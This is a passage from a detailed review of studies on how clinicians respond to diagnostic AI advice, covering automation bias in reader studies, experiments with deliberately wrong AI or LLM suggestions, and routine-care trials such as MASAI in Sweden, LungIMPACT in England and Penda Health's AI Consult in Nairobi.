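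But the AI and the radiologist are looking at the same X-ray. If the AI has responded to the faint shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, its result adds no information and the right answer is still 20%. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists treat the AI's result as independent evidence, so they go to 30% anyway. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although combining the two views ideally would have lowered them.

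So the same person can give the AI too little weight in general and still follow it too closely on a particular image. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would address only the first problem. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics paper on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also finds automation neglect, so the effect is less likely to be specific to this experiment.

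Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best left to either the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. This result depends on radiologists continuing to make mistakes when they combine the AI's output with their own judgment. If they learned to combine the two correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI.

### Studies in which AI narrowed the gap

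Many reader studies have found more encouraging results, especially for beginners. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 readers at a hospital in Taiwan on 125 X-rays. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can be fatal if doctors miss it. The readers included radiographers, who take the X-rays and are often the first to see them.

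| Group (three readers each) | AUC without AI | AUC with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 0.908 | 0.933 |
| Senior radiology residents | 0.850 | 0.889 |
| Senior radiographers | 0.840 | 0.879 |
| Junior radiology residents | 0.777 | 0.864 |
| Postgraduate-year residents | 0.711 | 0.832 |
| Junior radiographers | 0.607 | 0.837 |

With AI, the gap between the best and worst groups' scores shrank from 0.30 to 0.10. The AI alone scored 0.965, higher than any group using it. Everyone read without AI first and with it a month later, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but probably not most of the junior radiographers' gain.

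Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, gave 20 X-rays to 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments. In the subtle cases, the share of pneumothoraces that the doctors caught rose from 54.8% to 85.0% with AI. Doctors at every level of seniority ordered significantly more CT scans after seeing the AI's output. Every output was correct, so the study measured *r* in the equation for assisted accuracy, the response to right outputs, but could not measure *w*, the response to wrong ones. The scoring also made it impossible for the share caught to fall, because a case counted as caught if the doctor either suspected a pneumothorax at first or ordered a CT scan after seeing the AI's output.

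Clinicians also did better with AI in two smaller studies. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the average AUC of three less experienced readers rose from 0.735 to 0.818 with AI, and agreement among all five readers rose from 0.49 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, three surgeons judged skeletal maturity from 50 X-rays. With AI, one surgeon's accuracy rose from 86% to 88%, another's from 78% to 88%, and the third's from 72% to 86%. With 50 cases, a score of 72% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the weakest surgeon might have improved somewhat on a second attempt even without AI.

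The pattern has exceptions. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of AI for three-dimensional mammograms, found no significant improvement for either junior or senior radiologists. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, residents gave higher suspicion scores with AI, but the categories they assigned did not change significantly. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, another meta-analysis, found that juniors using AI still performed worse than seniors using it, after adjusting for the type of scan.

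### Whether the results conflict

The two sets of results are more compatible than they look. A reader's score with AI is their score without it plus their gain, so across readers

Var(with AI) = Var(without AI) + Var(gain) + 2·Cov(without AI, gain)

If an AI helped everyone equally, the last two terms would be zero and the spread would not change. The spread narrows only when weaker readers gain enough more than stronger ones to make the covariance strongly negative. So if the spread narrows, the AI's effect must differ between users. Across the six groups in the pneumothorax table, the standard deviation of the AUCs fell from 0.10 to 0.03, and the gains had a standard deviation of 0.07. Yu and colleagues also found that gains differed, but weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more, so the AI did not consistently narrow the spread.

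The choice of readers probably explains much of this. Yu and colleagues studied qualified radiologists, while Ho and colleagues included radiographers with less than a year's experience. The three qualified radiologists in the Taiwanese study gained only 0.025, and comparing them with one another would reveal little about who benefits. The AI systems also differed. The pneumothorax software was far better than most of its users at one well-defined task, so beginners gained by following it. The AI in the larger experiment was only moderately better than the typical radiologist, and readers had to weigh 15 predictions at once.

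Group averages can also hide differences between individuals. Three junior radiographers might improve by 0.23 on average while one of them hardly improves, and a study with three people per group is too small to estimate how common that is. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* notes that studies also define "junior" differently.

Researchers still disagree about whether experience predicts how much qualified radiologists benefit from AI. Yu and colleagues have the better evidence, with many more readers and a correction for chance, but they tested only one AI system on one type of image. It seems reasonable to expect a good AI to help novices more than specialists, but any particular radiologist may not benefit.

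### Limits of reader studies

Most of these studies included a far higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic would see. Pneumothorax was present in 42% of the Taiwanese X-rays and half of the Turkish ones, and Goh and colleagues gave their 17 mammogram readers 500 cases, 250 of them cancers. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* explains that it used an even split because this gives more precise estimates from a limited number of readings. But adding diseased cases also makes the AI's flags right more often. The device whose flags were right about one time in twelve in the screening clinic would be right nine times in ten if half the patients were ill. A novice who accepts every flag will therefore do well in the study but could cause many unnecessary biopsies in the clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a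 systematic review, warns that the methods of reader studies may also favour the AI in other ways. Yu and colleagues did not add extra diseased cases, so their data are less open to the objection about disease rates.

No patient's care depended on the answers either. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether this made the readers careless. The readers were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally reported the same X-rays, and offering some readers a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. These results suggest that the readers were making a real effort, but they are weaker evidence of how a radiologist would treat an AI's warning when ignoring it could lead to a lawsuit.

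The readers were also new to the software. Many of Yu and colleagues' radiologists used the AI on only 30 cases, and because the conditions came in random order, the researchers couldn't track whether anyone got better at using it. Habits can change over a longer period. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%.

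## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice

Ordinary reader studies contain too few AI mistakes to measure how clinicians respond to them. If an AI is right 95% of the time, showing each clinician 50 mistakes would take 1,000 cases, and the mistakes would tend to occur in cases that are also hard for people.

Researchers can avoid the shortage of AI errors, and sometimes the difficulty problem too, by controlling when the AI is wrong. Some invent the outputs, some insert errors into a real system's advice, and some collect a real system's mistakes until they have enough. These experiments mainly estimate the clinician's chance of deciding correctly when the output is wrong, which is *w* in the equation for assisted accuracy.

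### Mammograms with planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with a purported AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

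The table gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly. The last two columns show the result of putting those shares into the equation, for an AI that is right 90% or 70% of the time.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right (*r*) | Suggestion wrong (*w*) | Accuracy with a 90% accurate AI | Accuracy with a 70% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
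| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.7% | 64.4% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 78.6% | 71.3% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The gap in accuracy between them and the inexperienced group would be 2.6 percentage points with an AI that was always right, about 5 points with one that was right 90% of the time, and about 9.5 points with one that was right 70% of the time.

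The very experienced group also did slightly better when the suggestion was right. Their advantage therefore looks like better judgement, not just a general reluctance to accept advice, which would have lowered their *r*.

The experiment is much less informative about individuals. Among the inexperienced radiologists, the standard deviation of *w* was 14 points, but chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, because each person's *w* is based on only 12 mammograms.

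It is also unclear how much of the fall in accuracy the wrong suggestions caused. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to categorize even without a wrong suggestion. Since BI-RADS has several categories, a radiologist could also reject the wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. Even when the AI suggested the correct category, the radiologists picked a different one about a fifth of the time.

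### Missed cancers and false alarms

A smaller mammography experiment, published in July 2026, included the comparison with unaided reading that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The research team, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, used real mistakes made by a commercial product. The 60 cases in the final analysis included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 healthy women in whom it had marked something suspicious.

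The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the software failed to flag was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The cancers were the same in both readings, so their difficulty can't explain the fall. Practice can't explain it either, because it should have improved the second reading.

The team also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the software missed, the readers made slightly fewer fixations with AI (0.44 a second, against 0.47 without it) and held each one for slightly less time. Differences this small seem unlikely to explain a 32-point fall. The readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them.

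False alarms had the opposite effect. In healthy women whom the software had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The low starting figure means that most readers had found these images suspicious on their own. The software scored every mark it made, and a low score may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, it made three marks, scored 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked that case without AI, and only two did so with it.

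But false alarms can mislead people in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked harmless variations in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With nine readers split between three groups, one unusually trusting reader could have changed the pattern considerably.

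### When the AI shows its reasons

An explanation might help a clinician notice that an AI is wrong, for example by showing that it relied on an irrelevant part of an image. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with image-based explanations in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they ran a randomised survey of hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

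Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability of the lungs to do their job. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) was to be the cause. HealthDay (2023) reports that two cases came without AI, to establish each clinician's baseline. Other cases came with predictions from either a standard model or a systematically biased one, which repeats the same kind of mistake.

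With the standard model and its explanations, clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 points above the baseline. With the biased model it fell by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce the harm. On these figures, clinicians' overall accuracy at a hospital would fall below the baseline if more than about 28% of predictions were biased. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that developers still had a lot to do before clinicians could understand from explanations why a model had reached a decision.

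Perhaps the explanations were too crude. The Autism Diagnostic Identification Software (ADIS) gives much more detailed ones. In a child's medical notes, it underlines each sentence that it classifies as describing a behaviour in the diagnostic criteria for autism. It then counts the criteria met and suggests a diagnosis. The sentence classifier is BioBERT, an older and far smaller language model than those behind current chatbots.

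In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), Leroy, Lee and colleagues gave 21 clinicians four real cases each, two with an AI suggestion and two without, and asked whether they would refer the child for an autism evaluation. When the suggestion was right, the clinicians were right in 20 of 32 decisions (62.5%). When it was wrong, they were right in 4 of 10 (40.0%). They felt about equally confident whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Overall, they were right in 24 of 42 decisions with the AI (57.1%) and 28 of 42 without it (66.7%), so there is no sign that it helped.

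Ten decisions are very few, and they concerned only two children. For one child, whom the study calls River, clinicians were right in three of six decisions without the software and in two of six with its wrong suggestion. River's notes contained a sentence, left in by accident, stating that the child had autism. Four of the six clinicians who saw the software's contrary suggestion got the case wrong even though they had that sentence and the underlined evidence in front of them.

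### Erroneous advice from language models

An LLM gives advice in fluent text, often with reasons, so a mistake may be less obvious than a misplaced box on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such mistakes, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

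Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three doctors graded the diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from.

Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice included errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors.

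These averages understate the effect of one wrong recommendation, because the second group still had sound advice on three of its six cases. If the errors affected only the other three, the adjusted loss on those cases was about 28 points. The effect on doctors who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger still, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

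OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o with several generations of newer models. This matters less here than in most LLM studies because the researchers chose where to put the errors. A newer model should make fewer mistakes, but doctors could be just as likely to accept those it makes, or more likely if the model has a better reputation.

A later trial used a newer model but cannot settle this. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 72 doctors trained to use AI with ChatGPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since superseded too. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Both groups received them, because the trial tested a countermeasure, a display that rated how accurate each recommendation was likely to be. Doctors who saw the display scored 7.6 points higher, so the others were evidently still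 missing errors they could have caught. But without a group that received error-free advice, the trial cannot show how much harm the errors did.

### How often doctors would have made the same mistake anyway

A misleading case can lead a doctor and an AI to the same wrong diagnosis independently, so the AI did not necessarily cause the doctor's error when their wrong answers match. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, counts every such match as automation bias.

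*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients in April and May 2025. An assistant built on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both now well out of date, listened and suggested possible diagnoses. The doctor could see the suggestions in 140 randomly chosen consultations. In the other 120, the assistant still ran but its suggestions were hidden.

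The researchers chose difficult cases on purpose, and the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's main suggestion.

| Assistant's main suggestion | Doctor could see it | Hidden from the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

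Doctors who saw the assistant's wrong suggestions made the diagnosis it suggested 57% of the time, compared with 40% for doctors who never saw them. The 57% figure therefore overstates how often the assistant misled doctors. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

Seeing the assistant's suggestions increased doctors' agreement with them by about 18 points when they were right and about 16 when they were wrong. The doctors seem to have become more willing to accept the assistant's diagnoses without getting much better at telling good ones from bad. They still benefited on balance because the assistant was right more often than wrong. The adjusted share of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. These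 results call for some caution because at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker, Medsys AI.

### Who is most easily misled

Experience gives some protection in most of these experiments. When the suggested BI-RADS category was too high, inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had an average bias score of 4.0, against 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. The difference was largest in the autism study. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had not finished their medical training got none of four decisions right, while those who had finished got four of six right. When the software was right, the trainees did slightly better than the others, with 11 of 16 decisions correct against 9 of 16. Leroy and colleagues suggest that experienced clinicians may sometimes be too sceptical, which is plausible, but a difference of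 two decisions in 16 is hardly evidence for it.

The protection from experience may also come late in a career. In the mammography experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists were right only 5 percentage points more often than inexperienced ones, while very experienced radiologists were right about 21 points more often than the moderately experienced.

Whether the advice is right can matter more than who receives it. *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) studied 223 doctors and nurses who checked photographs of wounds for maceration, the softening of skin that stays wet. According to a summary of the paper, the AI influenced their 1,338 decisions more than any factor related to the clinician did. The mammography figures fit this pattern. Inexperienced radiologists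 were 60 points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were 26 points more accurate than inexperienced ones.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that correct advice in the wound study made an accurate decision ten times as probable, and that wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only from 10% or less. Ten times the odds would raise accuracy from 50% to about 91%.

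Specialists also seem harder to mislead than non-specialists. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier wound study in which non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with incorrect outputs more often. Specialty and experience are hard to separate, because a specialist has usually seen many more cases of the relevant kind, while even a very experienced surgeon may be a novice at reading mammograms.

Liu and colleagues report that people also defer more as an output gets harder to verify independently. This may explain why the mammography software's misses did much more damage than its false alarms. A reader can check a mark by looking at one spot, but finding what the software missed requires searching the whole image, a task the software seemed to have done already.

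Difficult cases raise the same problem because the clinician has less to check the advice against. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases. The review notes that no comparable experiment has exposed sonographers to wrong advice during a live ultrasound scan, when they must also decide where to point the probe.

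Difficult cases may also be where people gain most from good advice. Cusacovich and colleagues found that their assistant improved doctors' performance by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and worsened it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. The weakest doctors also gained most. But the study defined difficulty and ability by how the doctors did without AI in the same experiment, so some of the apparent gain may be luck. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring skill and benefit on separate cases. Cusacovich and colleagues rightly treat both patterns as ideas for further research.

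Researchers have studied working conditions less than clinicians' traits. The AI assistant seemed to help less when a doctor had had many consultations in the previous two hours, but the result was not statistically significant (P = 0.08). The analysis also measured accuracy across all consultations, so we cannot tell from it whether busy doctors accepted more of the wrong suggestions.

### Do these experiments exaggerate the danger?

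Most of these systems were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Their suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 47% of the cases in the Nottingham study, and half of the cases given to the doctors who received altered ChatGPT advice. In a critical review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

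The objection is clearly right about overall accuracy. Nobody should expect inexperienced radiologists to get 80% of mammograms wrong because their hospital uses an AI. The equation accounts for this by giving *w* less weight when mistakes are rarer.

It is less clear that the experiments exaggerate how people respond to each mistake. People who see an AI make repeated mistakes may check it more carefully than they would check a device that is nearly always right. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, which tend to look plausible. The Nottingham team used real mistakes and still found a large effect.

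On the other hand, clinicians who treat real patients have more reason to check the AI's advice, and can find out later that it was wrong. The best comparison from practice is the atrial fibrillation study cited in *Black Box Warning*, where clinicians accepted wrong readings in a quarter of cases, well below the error rates in the mammography experiments. But many doctors can check a heart tracing themselves in under a minute, so the task may be easier as well as more realistic.

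A different criticism is that wrong advice gets too much attention. A 2024 preprint by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues is titled *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Dratsch and colleagues' figures give this view some support. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, their inexperienced radiologists would misgrade about 26 of every 100 mammograms, 18 where the AI's suggestion was right and 8 where it was wrong. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, those numbers would be 14 and 24. So with an accurate device, persuading people to accept correct outputs could prevent more mistakes than teaching them to catch wrong ones, provided they don't also start accepting more wrong ones.

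The two kinds of mistake still have different consequences. If a screening AI missed 10% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity for those cancers fell by 32 percentage points, as in the Nottingham study, overall sensitivity would fall by 3.2 points. To make up for this, the AI would have to raise readers' sensitivity for the other 90% of cancers by about 3.6 points. A good device might well manage that, but the women whose cancers it helped to find would be different from those whose cancers readers missed because of it.

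## Trials in routine care

A trial in routine care measures the net effect of an AI device under ordinary working conditions. Researchers randomly assign patients, clinicians or working days to care with or without the AI, then compare the outcomes.

In such a trial, patients have the disease at its ordinary rate, so most of the AI's flags may be wrong, as in the screening clinic described earlier. Clinicians have other patients waiting and will have to answer for their mistakes. The measured effect includes every correct flag they dismissed and every wrong output they accepted. The trial estimates the average *T* in the equation for assisted accuracy and compares it with accuracy without AI, so researchers don't need to know *r* or *w*. But they can't recover *r* and *w* from the result unless they also record what the AI showed and what the clinician then did.

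### Mammography screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomised 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and the second could see the first one's assessment. The other half had a new procedure that used Transpara, a commercial AI system that scores each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10.

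The score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. The table shows the procedure and the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. Both come from the trial's interim safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues.

| AI risk score | Women | Radiologists reading | AI marks on the image | Cancers found |
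|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 |
| 10, below the extra-high-risk threshold | 2,385 | Two | Yes | 72 |
| 10, extra high risk (the top 1% or so) | 490 | Two | Yes | 136 |

The other 306 women got no score from the software and had standard double reading. Radiologists could see the score in their worklist before they opened the mammogram. They first read the image without the AI's marks, then turned them on. Their instructions were to recall women in the extra-high-risk group for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

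Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score at the start because they wanted to make use of automation bias. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms among low scores, knowing that cancer was rare there, and to miss fewer cancers among high scores, knowing that it was common there. Someone worried about the bias might instead hide the score until the radiologist had formed an opinion.

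Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report 338 cancers among 53,043 women screened with AI (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 among 52,872 screened without it (5.0 per 1,000). The numbers of false alarms were almost the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, about 1.2 per woman instead of 2.1.

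Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed clear. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which was its aim, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

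Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity came mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity would therefore have risen even if many of the extra cancers were harmless. It is somewhat reassuring that Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are among the least likely to progress.

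Radiologists often overrode the AI. In the interim analysis, they recalled only 189 of the 490 women in the extra-high-risk group, despite the instruction, and 136 of those they recalled had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have raised recalls in the AI group by 35%, from 861 to 1,162. Some of the 301 may have had a cancer that appeared later, but most were probably healthy. Radiologists who trusted the same software more could have produced many more false alarms.

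The effect may also have changed during the trial. AI increased detection by 20% in the first 80,000 women and by 29% overall. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones leaves 94 cancers in 13,047 women with AI and 59 in 12,848 without, an increase of 57%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have grown used to the AI and come to trust it more as they saw what happened to the women they recalled. But the difference between the two periods could be due to chance, since a rough test gives a P value of about 0.16. Some of the later cancers may also be from women in the first period whose results came in after the interim count.

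These results come from the whole procedure, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. A hospital that bought Transpara but hid the scores, or let trainees read alone, would be using a procedure that MASAI did not test. Two earlier prospective studies from Sweden and Hungary, which used AI in other ways, found only 4–5% more cancers. The difference from MASAI might come from the software, the procedure, or both.

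It might also come from the radiologists. All 16 who took part worked at one reading centre, and 14 had more than five years' experience. Lång and colleagues say that radiologists' variability will probably matter more than technical factors. But neither their paper nor the one by Hernström and colleagues reports how many cancers each radiologist found or how many flags each dismissed.

### Chest X-rays in five English hospital groups

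AI can also change the order in which X-rays are read without changing how they are read. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. The trial, LungIMPACT, covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by primary care between July 2023 and December 2024.

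The software analysed X-rays every day, but it moved suspicious ones to the front of the queue only on randomly chosen days. According to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, an interview study that ran alongside the trial, the software also produced a copy of each image with the suspicious area marked and the finding named. The trial therefore measured the effect of prioritisation, not that of having the AI's opinion.

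Prioritisation cut the median time to a radiology report from 47 hours to 34, but it did not speed up later care. Patients who had a CT scan waited a median of 53 days for it in both groups. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Neither measure differed significantly at any of the five trusts.

The 13 hours probably matter little because the next step takes weeks. English guidance recommends a CT scan on the same day as a suspicious X-ray, but only 172 patients in the trial had one. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients straight to CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI prioritisation for these X-rays. A hospital might get a different result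 if, besides installing the software, it had free CT slots and someone available to read flagged X-rays at once.

The AI and the radiology report disagreed on 30.3% of X-rays in the trial. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing that needed action in 81% of them, so most of the disagreements were probably harmless. (The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, 76%, apparently because it counts 1,756 unreviewed X-rays as needing action.)

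The AI classed the X-ray as abnormal for 503 of the 558 patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, but the radiology report called 53 of those X-rays normal. These 53 patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when the AI and the report both found something abnormal. This looks like under-reliance on the AI, but the AI may have flagged something unrelated to the cancer, and faint tumours take longer to diagnose with or without it. The paper breaks down its main results by trust, calendar quarter and sex, but not by who wrote the report.

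### An LLM safety check in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. When Obong'o and colleagues studied these clinics, clinicians had to press a button to get LLM advice. Penda then replaced the button with a system that runs automatically.

The new version of the tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the record whenever a clinician finished an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green mark meant no concern, and a yellow one came with advice that the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert opened a window that clinicians had to acknowledge, but they could still leave their decision unchanged.

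*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied almost 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to an AI decision support tool, which left 57 clinicians with it and 49 without. The tool ran silently for the second group, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which group a visit came from, then looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits.

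In the first month, clinicians had some initial training and otherwise used the tool as they liked. Penda then began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers told each clinician how many of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert and how they ranked against their peers, and praised those who used the tool well. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with AI Consult in each period.

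| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks, with active deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These relative reductions correspond, in the second period, to a fall in diagnostic errors from about 35% of visits to 29%, and in treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The doctors on the panel often disagreed about what counted as an error, and they judged only the written record. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in what they wrote down. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

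The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert is the clearest sign that active deployment changed clinicians' behaviour. At first it was 35–40% in both groups, which suggests clinicians were getting little from the alerts. It later fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts but stayed at about 40% among those who could not.

But other things changed besides coaching. During the first month, Penda also made the tool faster and rewrote its prompts to reduce unnecessary alerts, and at the start red alerts did not always appear. A baby with low oxygen levels died after a visit in this period. The tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Clinicians also had more practice by the second period. The difference between the two periods could also be partly due to chance,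 since a rough test based on the published confidence intervals gives P values of about 0.07 for treatment errors and 0.18 for diagnostic errors.

Korom and colleagues also reported how much clinicians varied in how often they left red alerts unresolved. The clinician at the 10th percentile, among the best at resolving them, went from leaving alerts unresolved in 20% of visits to leaving none unresolved. Clinicians in the middle of the group also improved considerably. The clinician at the 90th percentile got worse again towards the end, and the researchers suspect that such clinicians were generally disengaged. Active deployment may therefore have improved the average while widening the gap between the most and least responsive users.

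Some clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool and stayed at 45–50% in the other group. These clinicians were making better decisions before they saw the AI's advice, so counting how often they accepted or rejected it would not measure this improvement.

### The later trial in the same clinics

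*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with a stricter test, which began in the same network four days after the first study ended. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to hospital or a harmful prescription. Nobody offered clinicians extra incentives to use the tool.

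Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians reversed the direction of the result, giving an odds ratio of 0.77 in favour of the AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the benefit was not statistically significant. The reversal probably occurred because the two groups of clinicians worked at different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other.

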